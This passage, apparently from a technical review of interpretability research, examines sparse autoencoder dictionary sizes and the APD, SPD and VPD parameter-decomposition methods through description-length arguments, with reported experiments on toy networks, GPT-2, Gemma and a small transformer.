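Some dictionary size might still give the network's basic units, even if smaller and larger dictionaries distort them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and *atomic*, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

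To test for completeness, the team trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features, and also used two SAEs for Gemma. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the error fell, the feature contained information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rose, the feature duplicated information already in the smaller SAE, so they swapped it for its counterparts there. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the features by cosine similarity, with a cutoff of 0.7 for GPT-2 that they chose after exploring the data.

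Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these was for the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE's squared error was 3.29 on inputs where this feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error differed less, at 2.52 and 2.23. Smaller SAEs therefore miss some information altogether, and a larger one adds new features as well as finer versions of existing ones.

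To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the feature directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 units to describe 49,152 directions, with about four units active per direction. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into units for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Given only descriptions of the active units, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The units also resembled the features of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2, which suggests that large dictionaries partly consist of combinations of features from smaller ones.

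But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so these breakdowns miss nearly half of what distinguishes one feature from another. The test also used random features as the wrong answers, which made it easier. The evidence shows that many features share parts, but it doesn't show that every feature is a combination. Leask and colleagues studied two language models and no very large SAEs. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

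A description-length rule would make that choice less arbitrary, but it wouldn't guarantee atomic features, because it too can favour combined ones.

### Nested dictionaries

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) changes the training objective to help a single SAE keep both general and specific features. A *Matryoshka SAE* contains a series of dictionaries, each of which includes the previous one. In the main experiment on Gemma 2, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activations as well as they could without the rest, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Features in the smallest dictionary have to be useful without the specialised ones, so a feature for female names can't have a gap that only a "Lily" feature fills.

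The team compared these SAEs with a common type, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on the first-letter task | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating single concepts. As the dictionary grew, they improved or held steady on most measures, while other designs often got worse. Training them took about 50% longer.

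The description-length formula would choose the BatchTopK SAE over the Matryoshka SAE. With the same L0 and 65,536 features, both messages take 40 × (7 + 16) = 920 bits per token, and the BatchTopK message is more accurate. The entropy version wouldn't necessarily reverse this, but it could, because it gives shorter messages when a few common features account for more of the activity. Matryoshka training also doesn't require a general feature to be active before a specific one, so the sender can't automatically use the code that sends "animal" before "bird". Ayonrinde and colleagues propose tree-structured decoders that do impose this rule, and Fel and colleagues' blocks work similarly.

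The nesting constraints in Matryoshka SAEs do not guarantee that the same features recur across training runs or sparsity levels (*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared dictionaries trained from different random starting points on Pythia-160M, a small language model. At an L0 of about 32, Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.71 and 0.67 on two measures of agreement between runs, while BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.83 and 0.78. Matryoshka SAEs may therefore give more sensible general features but a less repeatable dictionary.

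### When L0 is too low or too high

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice and compare SAEs by plotting it against reconstruction error. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that SAEs with an L0 below the true number of active features learn the wrong features, and that these plots make such SAEs look better than they are.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model has 50 known features, of which 11 are active on average, and some tend to occur together. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 18, some learned features were mixtures, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every learned feature was a mixture, yet the SAE's squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the correct features at the same L0. As in the theory of Mencattini and colleagues, a tight limit on active features favors mixing features that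 occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so the researchers looked for an indirect sign of mixing. Features that contain parts of one another point in more similar directions, so they measured the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of feature directions. This average was lowest at the true L0 in the toy model. They also trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. In both, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, classifiers limited to a few SAE features also performed best near that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

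With 32,768 features, the simple formula gives 200 × (7 + 15) = 4,400 bits per token for an L0 of 200, compared with 1,100 for an L0 of 50. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, the shorter explanation is wrong as well as less accurate. Their evidence from language models is weaker than their toy result, because performance on classification tasks is only indirect evidence that features are correct. For some layers the similarity is almost flat over a wide range of L0, and they recommend using it mainly to rule out values that are clearly too low. They suspect that at an L0 of 750 some features were active too often and others too rarely, in which case no single L0 would suit all of them.

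### The choosing problem

Even with a fixed dictionary, sparsity and accuracy may not determine which features explain an activation vector. Suppose that the dictionary contains directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ = f₂ − αf₁, leaving aside the rescaling that gives each direction the same length. Then

f₁ + f₂ = (1 + α)f₁ + f₃.

Features 1 and 2 describe this vector exactly, and so do features 1 and 3. Both descriptions have two active features and no error, so the usual criteria don't favor either one. This is the *choosing problem*. If a language model has labelled features 2 and 3 differently, the two descriptions will give different explanations of the same vector.

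The SAE's encoder always outputs the same one of the two descriptions, but another encoder trained for the same dictionary might output the other. Penalising the sum of the strengths would favour features 1 and 2 when α is positive. But this penalty is a third criterion, and neither sparsity nor accuracy is a reason to choose it over, say, a penalty on the sum of squares.

The MDL remedy is to compare descriptions by their length in bits instead of by L0. Let α be 3, and suppose that feature 1 has strength 1 on half of the tokens where it is active and strength 4 on one in 64. Stating the strength then takes one bit in the first description and six in the second. If features 2 and 3 take the same number of bits to describe, the first description is five bits shorter. L0 is a whole number on any single token, so ties are common, whereas exact ties in bits should be rare.

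This remedy is circular because the frequencies come from an encoder. If the encoder often used features 1 and 3, a strength of 4 would be common and get a short code, so the bit count would favour the encoder's own choice. A sender could avoid this by choosing the descriptions and the code together to minimise the total bit count over all tokens. That defines a best answer, but finding it is much harder than running an encoder. A difference of one or two bits on a token would also be weak evidence for one explanation over another.

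Some researchers look for uniqueness in the dictionary instead. A theorem by Donoho and Elad, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite, guarantees that the sparsest description is unique if it has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active features, where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. This guarantee can't cover the GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features and an L0 of 65. Among that many directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute similarity of at least 0.036, which limits the guarantee to 14 active features. Descriptions with more features may still be unique, since the theorem covers the worst case. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet conditions of this kind. It also suggests that the simple encoders in most SAEs aren't powerful enough to find the solutions the theory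 describes.

Choosing between whole dictionaries by description length raises a different problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the procedure of Ayonrinde and colleagues can't pick an L0 for a given dictionary size, because it only compares SAEs with nearly equal errors, and changing L0 changes the error. In their toy model, the choice depends on how much error is tolerated. If the tolerance is a squared error of 3, the mixed SAE with an L0 of 5 qualifies and gives a shorter message than the correct dictionary, which needs more active features. A tolerance of 2 excludes the mixed SAE. Fel and colleagues include the remaining error in their count, so they can compare dictionaries with unequal errors, but their count also depends on a tolerance.

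## How can a network's weights be split into the shortest set of mechanisms?

A network's weights are a fixed list of numbers, so pieces that must add up to them have much less freedom than a dictionary of features, whose size is hard to settle because it can keep growing. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) used this constraint in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which introduced *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (APD). APD treats all the weights as one long vector and splits it into parameter components that add up to it (*faithfulness*, here to the weights and not only to the outputs). As few components as possible should matter for any one input (*minimality*), and each should use as little machinery as possible (*simplicity*).

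Braun and colleagues measure simplicity by the ranks of a component's matrices. A rank-one matrix reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output, and each additional rank adds another pair of directions.

Suppose a language model has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they form one vector. Removing that vector should affect the model's outputs only on inputs where the model uses this fact.

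### Why weights instead of activations

Features found by an SAE describe the results of a computation. To describe the computation itself, a researcher must also state how the features in one layer connect to those in the next, and SAE training doesn't limit the number of these connections. A larger dictionary has more connections, even when the layer does something simple. For example, a *transcoder* is a dictionary trained to predict a layer's output from its input. If the layer only applies a linear map to d numbers, a transcoder can describe this map with more and more features, each active less often. Braun and colleagues argue that parameter components can't split in this way, because the extra pieces would no longer add up to the weights.

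For example, let the layer be the identity matrix on two numbers, and let its input be one of five features whose directions form a regular pentagon. A transcoder can give each feature its own direction, so that only one is active at a time. Splitting the weights in the same way would take five rank-one matrices, one per feature, that add up to the identity. Each matrix would pass on only two fifths of its own feature, and the other four would supply the remaining three fifths. Removing those four would change the output, so all five count as active on every input, even though two rank-one matrices are enough to add up to the identity.

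Braun and colleagues also hope that weights will explain why related features, such as those for Einstein, scientists and Germany, point in similar directions. They guess that later layers apply the same mechanisms to all of these features, but they have not tested this. Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers, said in the podcast episode *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that the components might have an unexplained geometry of their own.

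### The bits for one input

Suppose first that every component is a rank-one matrix in a single layer. A sender wants to tell a receiver, who already has the components, which of them the network used on an input. The sender uses the same code as for an SAE's feature list, but replaces each feature's strength with a component's *attribution*, a number that measures its influence on the output. If there are C components and an attribution takes α bits, describing each active component takes α + log₂ C bits. With 1,000 components, 10 of them active, and α = 8, the message takes about 180 bits. Sending all 1,000 attributions would take 8,000 bits.

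A mechanism may also have a higher rank or extend over several layers. Braun and colleagues treat it as a group of rank-one pieces that are active together. The group needs only one index but still needs one attribution per piece. If R_c is the rank of component c, added up over all layers, the description length for an input x is

L_MDL(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α R_c), summed over the active components,

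which splits into two terms:

L_MDL(x) = log₂ C × (number of active components) + α × (total rank of active components).

The first term expresses minimality and the second expresses simplicity. The count leaves out faithfulness, which Braun and colleagues handle with a separate penalty, the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the components, without converting it into bits. The count also omits the bits needed to describe the components, as Ayonrinde and colleagues omit the decoder. That description can be long, because each component is a vector as long as the network's whole list of weights. L_MDL therefore measures how briefly one can state which mechanisms acted on an input, and it can be small even when the full list of mechanisms is longer than the weights.

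### When two components should become one

The value of α determines how finely the method divides a network. Take two rank-one components, each active on a share p of inputs, and let r be the chance that one is active given that the other is. Kept apart, they cost 2p(α + log₂ C) bits per input on average. A merged component has rank two and must be active whenever either of them would be, which happens on a share p(2 − r) of inputs. Its average cost is therefore p(2 − r)(2α + log₂ C). Merging saves bits when

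r > 2α / (2α + log₂ C).

Braun and colleagues don't state this threshold, but it follows from their loss if we keep C fixed. With 1,000 components, it gives:

| Bits per attribution (α) | Merge if r exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 0.87 |

When α is small, an index takes many more bits than an attribution, so merging components shortens the description even if they are only occasionally active together. At α = 0, all components merge into the original network. As α grows, merging shortens the description for fewer pairs. Braun and colleagues write that all components have rank one in the limit, but two components that are always active together should merge at any finite α, because sharing an index saves log₂ C bits and adds none.

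This leads to some odd mergers. In Filan's example of a car, the steering wheel and the speedometer are both in use whenever the car is moving, so r is 1 and they would count as a single mechanism. Sharkey accepted this and agreed that the data must include situations that separate the two. He also accepted that some small networks, such as those trained on modular addition, may use all their mechanisms on every input, in which case APD would return the whole network.

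Attributions are real numbers, so researchers must choose their precision, and the theory doesn't determine α. Filan asked whether MDL should settle such choices, as it settles how many terms to include in a regression. Sharkey expected at best a frontier of good trade-offs rather than a single optimum, because researchers must fix some quantities, such as the permitted error, before minimising the others.

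### Unrelated networks with the right sum

Small L_MDL and a perfect sum do not guarantee that the components have anything to do with the network. Braun and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose that a network θ can do many tasks, and that someone trains a small specialist network for each task, without looking at how θ works. Let P₁, P₂ and so on up to P_{C−1} be the weights of the specialists, and define one last component as the difference:

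P_C = θ − (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_{C−1}).

The components now add up to θ exactly, and for each input a single specialist reproduces the output. If the specialists have low enough rank, this decomposition also has a very short description, even though it explains nothing about θ.

To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues use a stricter definition of an inactive component. It isn't enough that the output survives when we remove all the inactive components at once. It must also survive when we remove only some of them, or shrink them part of the way to zero, in any combination. On an input for the first task, let us keep P₁ whole and multiply each other component P_c by some number r_c between 0 and 1. After collecting terms, the weights are

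r_C θ + (1 − r_C) P₁ + Σ (r_c − r_C) P_c, summed over the other specialists.

If every r_c is 1, this is the original network, and if every r_c is 0, it is the first specialist. In between, it is a mixture of two unrelated networks and random parts of the others, and there is no reason to expect it to work.

The strict rule requires a network's mechanisms to combine by addition in its weights, which Braun and colleagues call the *assumption of parameter linearity*. Some theories of how networks compute in superposition satisfy it up to a small amount of noise, and it held approximately in the team's toy models. They consider it an open empirical question whether realistic networks satisfy the assumption.

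### How APD approximates the count

Gradient descent needs smooth quantities, but the number of active components and the rank are whole numbers. Trying every combination of ablations would also take far too much computation. So APD replaces each term with a quantity it can compute.

1. It runs the network on an input and measures how steeply each output changes with each weight. Multiplying these slopes by a component's weights gives an estimate of how much the output would change without that component, which is its attribution.
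2. It keeps the k components with the largest attributions and runs the network again with only their sum as weights.
3. It adjusts these components so that the second output matches the first.
4. It penalises the *Schatten norm* of the active components. This is the sum of |λ|ᵖ over the singular values λ of their matrices, which are the strengths of the rank-one parts, with p at most 1.

In practice, k is an average over a batch, so some inputs can have more active components than others. For some models, the team also trained the components to match activations inside the network, because components can reproduce the network's output by a different computation from the one the network uses.

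These replacements change what the loss measures. Once k is fixed, the term for the number of active components is constant, so training can't trade an extra component for lower rank. The researcher sets that trade-off by choosing k. The Schatten norm would equal the rank if p were zero, but the main experiments used p = 0.9 or 1. At 0.9, doubling a component's weights leaves its rank unchanged but raises the penalty by a factor of 1.87, so the loss favours small weights as well as low rank. Attributions are also only linear estimates. An attribution can be close to zero even when removing the component completely has a large effect, for instance when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token.

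### Three toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they had reason to expect a particular answer.

The first network compresses its inputs into a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them, using x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each input is nonzero only 5% of the time. When only the third input is nonzero, the network needs only the third column of W, so the expected components are the columns, each written as a rank-one matrix. With five inputs and two dimensions, there should be five components, but singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, can find at most two. APD found all five, and all 40 in a version with 40 inputs and 10 dimensions. The components had a cosine similarity of at least 0.996 with the true columns but were 7% to 11% too short. The team suspects the shortfall comes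 from a conflict between the Schatten penalty and the output-matching loss.

The second network has to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so each function must share neurons with others. Each input is nonzero 1% of the time. APD started with 130 components because some become permanently inactive during training. It found one component for each of the 100 functions. When the researchers removed half of the components at random, the output barely changed if they kept the components for the active inputs, but changed a lot if they didn't. Some components also carried part of a second function, so the separation was incomplete.

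The third network does the same task with its 50 neurons split between two layers. APD again found components for single functions, now spanning both layers, but more components handled two functions than before.

The value of k explains much of the mixing. Setting k = 1 matches the average of one active input at a time, but active inputs then sometimes outnumber the permitted components, and more components learn two functions. The researchers therefore used k = 1.28, which often activates more components than there are active inputs, so some functions spread over several components. Limiting components to rank one in each layer nearly eliminated both problems.

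The team also hand-built a two-layer network that computes four trigonometric functions, each switched on by its own input. APD had particular difficulty with this network. The decomposition they show, which they describe as cherry-picked from many runs, still mixes some weights between functions.

The experiments show that the method can find components with the three desired properties. They are weaker evidence that these properties identify a network's real mechanisms, because the researchers used the same three properties to choose the expected answers. The team also searched for values of k that gave the expected answer, which nobody can do for a network whose mechanisms are unknown. Sharkey told Filan that he was undecided whether a network has a true decomposition or we just prefer the shortest and simplest one.

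The other obstacle is memory. Each component needs about as much as the whole network, so 1,000 components for a network with 100 million weights would require storing 100 billion numbers. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where the team worked, judged this first version too sensitive to its settings to be useful on large language models. The simplicity term also depends on how the network is built. A mechanism spread over two layers has a rank in each of them, so it can add more to the term than the same computation in one layer.

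### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced APD with SPD, which starts by writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, each the product of one column vector and one row vector. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, so SPD can still separate mechanisms in superposition. In the 50-neuron network, the two decomposed matrices contain 100,000 weights. APD's 130 components, stored as full matrices, would take 13 million numbers, whereas SPD's 200 subcomponents take 210,000.

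SPD also replaces attributions and k with a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1. Each subcomponent has its own very small network that predicts g on each input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 stays whole, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. The resulting network must still give the original output. This tests the strict ablation rule directly, and the specialists in the counterexample would probably fail quickly. But the test is incomplete because training draws only one random combination of multipliers per step, so a rare combination that breaks the output could go unnoticed. Deliberately choosing the most damaging ablations would be a harder test.

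The SPD loss adds up four terms:

- the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the subcomponents;
- the output error when random ablations apply to every layer at once, with weight β₁;
- the output error when they apply to one layer at a time, with weight β₂;
- the sum of all importances, each raised to a power p, with weight β₃.

Without the last term, the small networks could avoid any risk of error by predicting an importance of 1 everywhere. The first term keeps the sum close to the weights but doesn't make them equal. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues later added components that hold the remaining difference, so the sum is exact.

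### What SPD improved

On the superposition model, the subcomponents pointed in the same directions as the true columns, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. They also had almost the right length:

| Model | APD length relative to truth | SPD length relative to truth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions, identity matrix in the middle | failed | 0.99 |
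| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions, identity matrix in the middle | failed | 1.03 |

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the better lengths to dropping the Schatten penalty, since SPD penalises a subcomponent's importance but not its size. The last two rows test the claim about feature splitting, because the identity matrix does the same thing to every input. SPD split the matrix into two subcomponents in the small model and ten in the larger one, the fewest that can add up to it, although more were available.

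In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, SPD and APD both divided the matrix that feeds the neurons into one piece per input, but they disagreed about the matrix that carries the neurons' results to the output. APD divided it into about 100 components, one per input. SPD found 50 subcomponents that are active together on every input, which amounts to a single component of rank 50. The team had not known which answer to expect. They now believe that APD's was wrong because of a poor choice of k.

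L_MDL alone would have chosen APD's answer. With α = 8, about 100 components and one active input, APD's answer takes about 23 bits to describe, for a single component of rank one in each matrix. SPD's takes about 421 bits, because the message names a rank-one piece of the first matrix and the rank-50 component. The strict ablation rule counts against the shorter description. As in the pentagon, 100 rank-one pieces can't each produce their full output in a space of 50 dimensions and still add up to the right matrix. On average, each can supply only half of its own output, and the others must supply the rest. SPD's runs support this. With β₃ set too high, SPD also divided this matrix into roughly one piece per input, but the importances fell well below 1 and the output errors rose.

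SPD also handled a network that computes 102 functions with 51 neurons in three layers, whereas APD had struggled with more than two layers. SPD's results on the multi-layer networks still varied with the random starting point. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents used the neurons slightly too strongly, and the team doesn't know why.

### How much of the bit count remains

| Quantity | Idealised count | APD | SPD |
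|---|---|---|---|
| Active components | log₂ C bits each | k, set by the researcher | sum of importances × β₃ |
| Rank | α bits per unit | Schatten norm × tuned weight | always one per subcomponent |
| Merging | follows from α and log₂ C | depends on k and the tuned weight | separate step after training |
| Output error | not counted | × tuned weight | × β₁ and β₂ |

SPD keeps only the bit count's preference for few active subcomponents. Every subcomponent has rank one, so each active one should add the same α + log₂ C bits, and the sum of importances reasonably approximates the number of active subcomponents as long as most importances are close to 0 or 1. But β₃ now sets how much output error is acceptable in exchange for a smaller sum of importances, instead of counting bits. The team set it anywhere from 3 × 10⁻³ in the smallest model to 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the three-layer one. They argue that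 it is much easier to set than k. In an ideal case without noise, any value just above zero should work.

For networks whose mechanisms are unknown, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several checks on β₃. The ablated network should perform almost as well as the original, and some importances should reach 1 on most inputs. A researcher can also insert an identity matrix into a language model and see whether SPD recovers it as one high-rank mechanism. These checks can expose a bad setting, but they require the researcher to judge how much error is acceptable instead of comparing description lengths.

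SPD loses the saving from a shared index because its loss doesn't reward grouping subcomponents that act together. The grouping decision that α governed therefore moves to a later clustering step. In the toy models, the researchers could see the groups by eye. For other networks, they propose a clustering method based on APD's mixed code, with one index per group and one attribution per unit of rank, but leave developing it to future work.

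An SPD decomposition has no definite length until someone clusters its subcomponents. With α = 8 and 100 subcomponents per matrix, the 50 that are always active together take 732 bits as separate pieces and 407 as one component. The importances may also be too high to give the shortest description. Each small network receives only its own subcomponent's input, so it may assign high importance to a subcomponent that something in a later layer makes irrelevant.

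## When is a short account of the weights too short to be true?

SPD shrinks the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at random, so it can miss a rare combination of reductions that breaks the output. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published a successor, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), that searches for such combinations. On one prediction by a small language model, the search raised the number of subcomponents in the explanation from six to 150.

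### Searching for the worst ablation

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and causal importances. It still multiplies each subcomponent by a number m between its importance g and 1, which we can write as

m = g + (1 − g) r,

where r is between 0 and 1. SPD draws every r at random. VPD also draws random values, but it adds a second test in which gradient ascent adjusts the values of r to make the output as wrong as possible. Training then changes the subcomponents and importances to reduce the damage.

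Random ablations are too weak a test because they mostly cover average cases. Suppose one subcomponent raises an output and another lowers it by the same amount. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so an account that omits both looks accurate. But removing only one changes the output, so both are important under the strict ablation rule. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversarial test, an adversary could find ablations that made the output worse than random guessing.

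Running a fresh search at every training step would take too much computation, so the team keeps one set of values for r throughout training and improves it three times per batch. Because these values persist while the text changes from batch to batch, it is harder for the adversary to exploit the peculiarities of a single sentence.

VPD also replaces SPD's separate small networks for predicting importances with one transformer that takes the activations at every layer as input. The transformer can therefore learn that something in a later layer makes an earlier subcomponent irrelevant.

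### The remainder

Subcomponents that training has fitted to a weight matrix never add up to it exactly. VPD puts the difference into a *Δ-component*, one per matrix:

Δ = W − (sum of the subcomponents of W).

With the Δ-components included, the sum is exact. But a Δ-component can have any rank, so it could contain a large amount of computation that the explanation leaves out. VPD guards against this by fixing the Δ-component's importance at zero, so the adversary may remove it or keep any fraction of it. A penalty also keeps its entries small.

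The remainder still matters a little in the language model, whose loss rises from 2.71 to 2.72 without the Δ-components. The original model reached a loss of 2.72 after 82% of its training, so this small increase equals the improvement from about the last 18% of training.

### Paying for frequent use

A rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs. If two circuits write to the same direction but read from different ones, their sum still has rank one. There were signs of this in earlier decompositions, where some subcomponents did one thing when their input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The penalty on importances doesn't separate such pairs, because a combined subcomponent that matters at 200 positions in the text adds as much to the penalty as two subcomponents that matter at 100 positions each.

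VPD therefore adds a *frequency penalty*. If we ignore the power to which VPD raises each importance, the penalty is proportional to s log₂(1 + s), where s is the sum of a subcomponent's importances over a batch. The combined subcomponent then adds about 1,530 (200 × log₂ 201), while the two separate ones together add about 1,332 (2 × 100 × log₂ 101).

Bushnaq and colleagues offer a justification in bits. Rounding a subcomponent's numbers to b bits leaves an error of about a₁2⁻ᵇ, for some constant a₁. Suppose that an error of size δ raises the output error by a₂δⁿ at each of the s positions where the subcomponent matters. To keep the total below a limit ε, we need

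s × a₂ × (a₁2⁻ᵇ)ⁿ < ε, so b > (1/n) log₂ s + a constant.

Each doubling of s therefore requires 1/n more bits per number. If a receiver reads the subcomponent's contents at every position where it matters, the total number of bits read includes a term proportional to s log₂ s. The entropy code for features, by contrast, gives common features shorter names. The two don't conflict, because the entropy code measures the length of a feature's name, while the s log₂ s term comes from the length of a subcomponent's contents. But the team says it chose the form of the penalty largely by trial and error.

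The penalty does not distinguish a subcomponent with two jobs from a single general mechanism, so splitting the general mechanism into two narrow halves would lower the penalty as much as splitting the two-job subcomponent. The ablation test prevents the general mechanism from being split this way, because at positions that need one half, the adversary can switch the other half on and distort the output. In VPD, then, the simplicity terms alone would allow accounts that are too short or too finely divided, and the ablation test excludes them.

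### A language model in about 10,000 pieces

The team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on text from the Pile, a public dataset. They decomposed its 24 weight matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available, and 9,972 remained alive, meaning their average importance exceeded one in a million. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at any one position.

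The loss depends on which parts of the decomposition are kept. *Pretraining compute recovered* is the share of its training after which the original model had that loss.

| What remains in the network | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents shrunk at random, as far as their importances allow | 2.84 | 26.9% |
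| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The fourth row uses only the short account, about 205 subcomponents per position. It predicts text as well as the original model did after about 12% of its training. The random ablations in the third row do better, but they leave the "unimportant" subcomponents partly in place, so those subcomponents must together carry some useful computation.

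Bushnaq and colleagues cite a result for GPT-4. When an SAE with 16 million features replaced a single layer, the model performed as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They note that this figure assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

VPD is not directly trained to improve the result in the fourth row. The team reports that adding this result to the objective would make almost perfect scores easy to get, but that the scores would then be weak evidence that the subcomponents capture the model's own computation.

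Naming one of 9,972 subcomponents takes 13.3 bits, so naming 205 takes about 2,700 bits. Each subcomponent contains 1,536 numbers if it belongs to an attention matrix and 3,840 if it belongs to a neuron-layer matrix, so 205 of them contain between 1% and 3% as many numbers as the network's 28 million weights. The full list of live subcomponents contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the weights, and the Δ-components add another 28 million. VPD therefore shortens the account of what happens at one position, but not of the whole network.

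These counts also leave out the transformer that predicts the importances. Based on its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Although the receiver of a message about one input doesn't need this transformer, anyone predicting which subcomponents will matter on a new input needs either the transformer or a short verbal rule for each subcomponent that can replace it.

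### How hard should the adversary try?

The team tested the finished decomposition with a new adversary on 128 sequences of 512 tokens. This adversary had to use the same value of r for each subcomponent throughout the batch. The error is the KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original's and is zero when they agree.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original |
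|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. After 20 steps of searching, the model still writes text that makes some sense, but by 160 steps the account has failed. The claim that the other subcomponents "don't matter" at a given position therefore holds only up to some amount of searching.

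Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is the wrong goal. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits each add a little noise to the output, and the noise mostly cancels. If there are 10,000 such contributions of equal size and random sign, their sum is typically about 100 times the size of one. An adversary that removes all the negative ones leaves a sum about 5,000 times the size of one. To be robust to this adversary, an account would have to list every inactive circuit as important.

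The shared values of r are meant to stop the adversary from fitting noise in this way, but it could still do so because it has 38,912 values to adjust, plus one per Δ-component, to fit 65,536 positions. The collapse at 160 steps could therefore come from real defects in the decomposition, noise, or both. The team suspects that much higher robustness is achievable.

Robustness matters because it lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the output on input x₁ and another set explains it on x₂. If the strict rule holds, the union of the two sets also gives the right output on both inputs, because adding subcomponents that are unimportant on an input doesn't make the output wrong. A researcher could then build up from explanations of single sentences to an account of the whole model. The strict rule excludes unrelated specialist networks, whose short explanations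 of single inputs don't combine in this way.

The team doesn't have a full answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering which ablations people will perform. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents that matter in biology texts, and would want the model's output on other texts to stay the same. This ablation is very unlikely to match the noise on many other inputs. By this standard, an account that leaves out the inactive circuits is mostly faithful, and much shorter. But two people who plan different ablations could reasonably accept accounts of different lengths.

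### "The princess lost her crown"

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched twice for the subcomponents behind this prediction. Both times, they kept the decomposition fixed and trained new importances to be as low as possible while "her" remained likely. The first search used only the importances themselves as multipliers, and the second also required "her" to remain likely under random and adversarial ablations.

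| Probability of "her" | Six subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by the importances | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random ablation of the rest | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial ablation of the rest | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents fit a neat account with two pathways. Four carry information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through the first layer's neurons and the last layer's attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make an object pronoun more likely. This account has some predictive value. The same six subcomponents also produce "her" after "The lady lost", and removing the last subcomponent of the first pathway from the complete model changes its top prediction to "his".

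But this account leaves out whatever suppresses other predictions. When an adversary chooses which of the remaining subcomponents to restore, the prediction of "her" almost disappears. For the equivalent sentence about a prince, the adversarial search found 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same position in the princess explanation.

Which explanation is shorter depends on what the message has to convey. If it only has to convey the word "her", the word itself is shorter than either explanation. Naming one token from the model's vocabulary of 50,277 takes 15.6 bits, while naming six subcomponents takes about 80 bits and naming 150 takes about 1,990, even without saying where in the sentence they act. As with the XOR table, the shortest description of the behaviour contains no mechanism.

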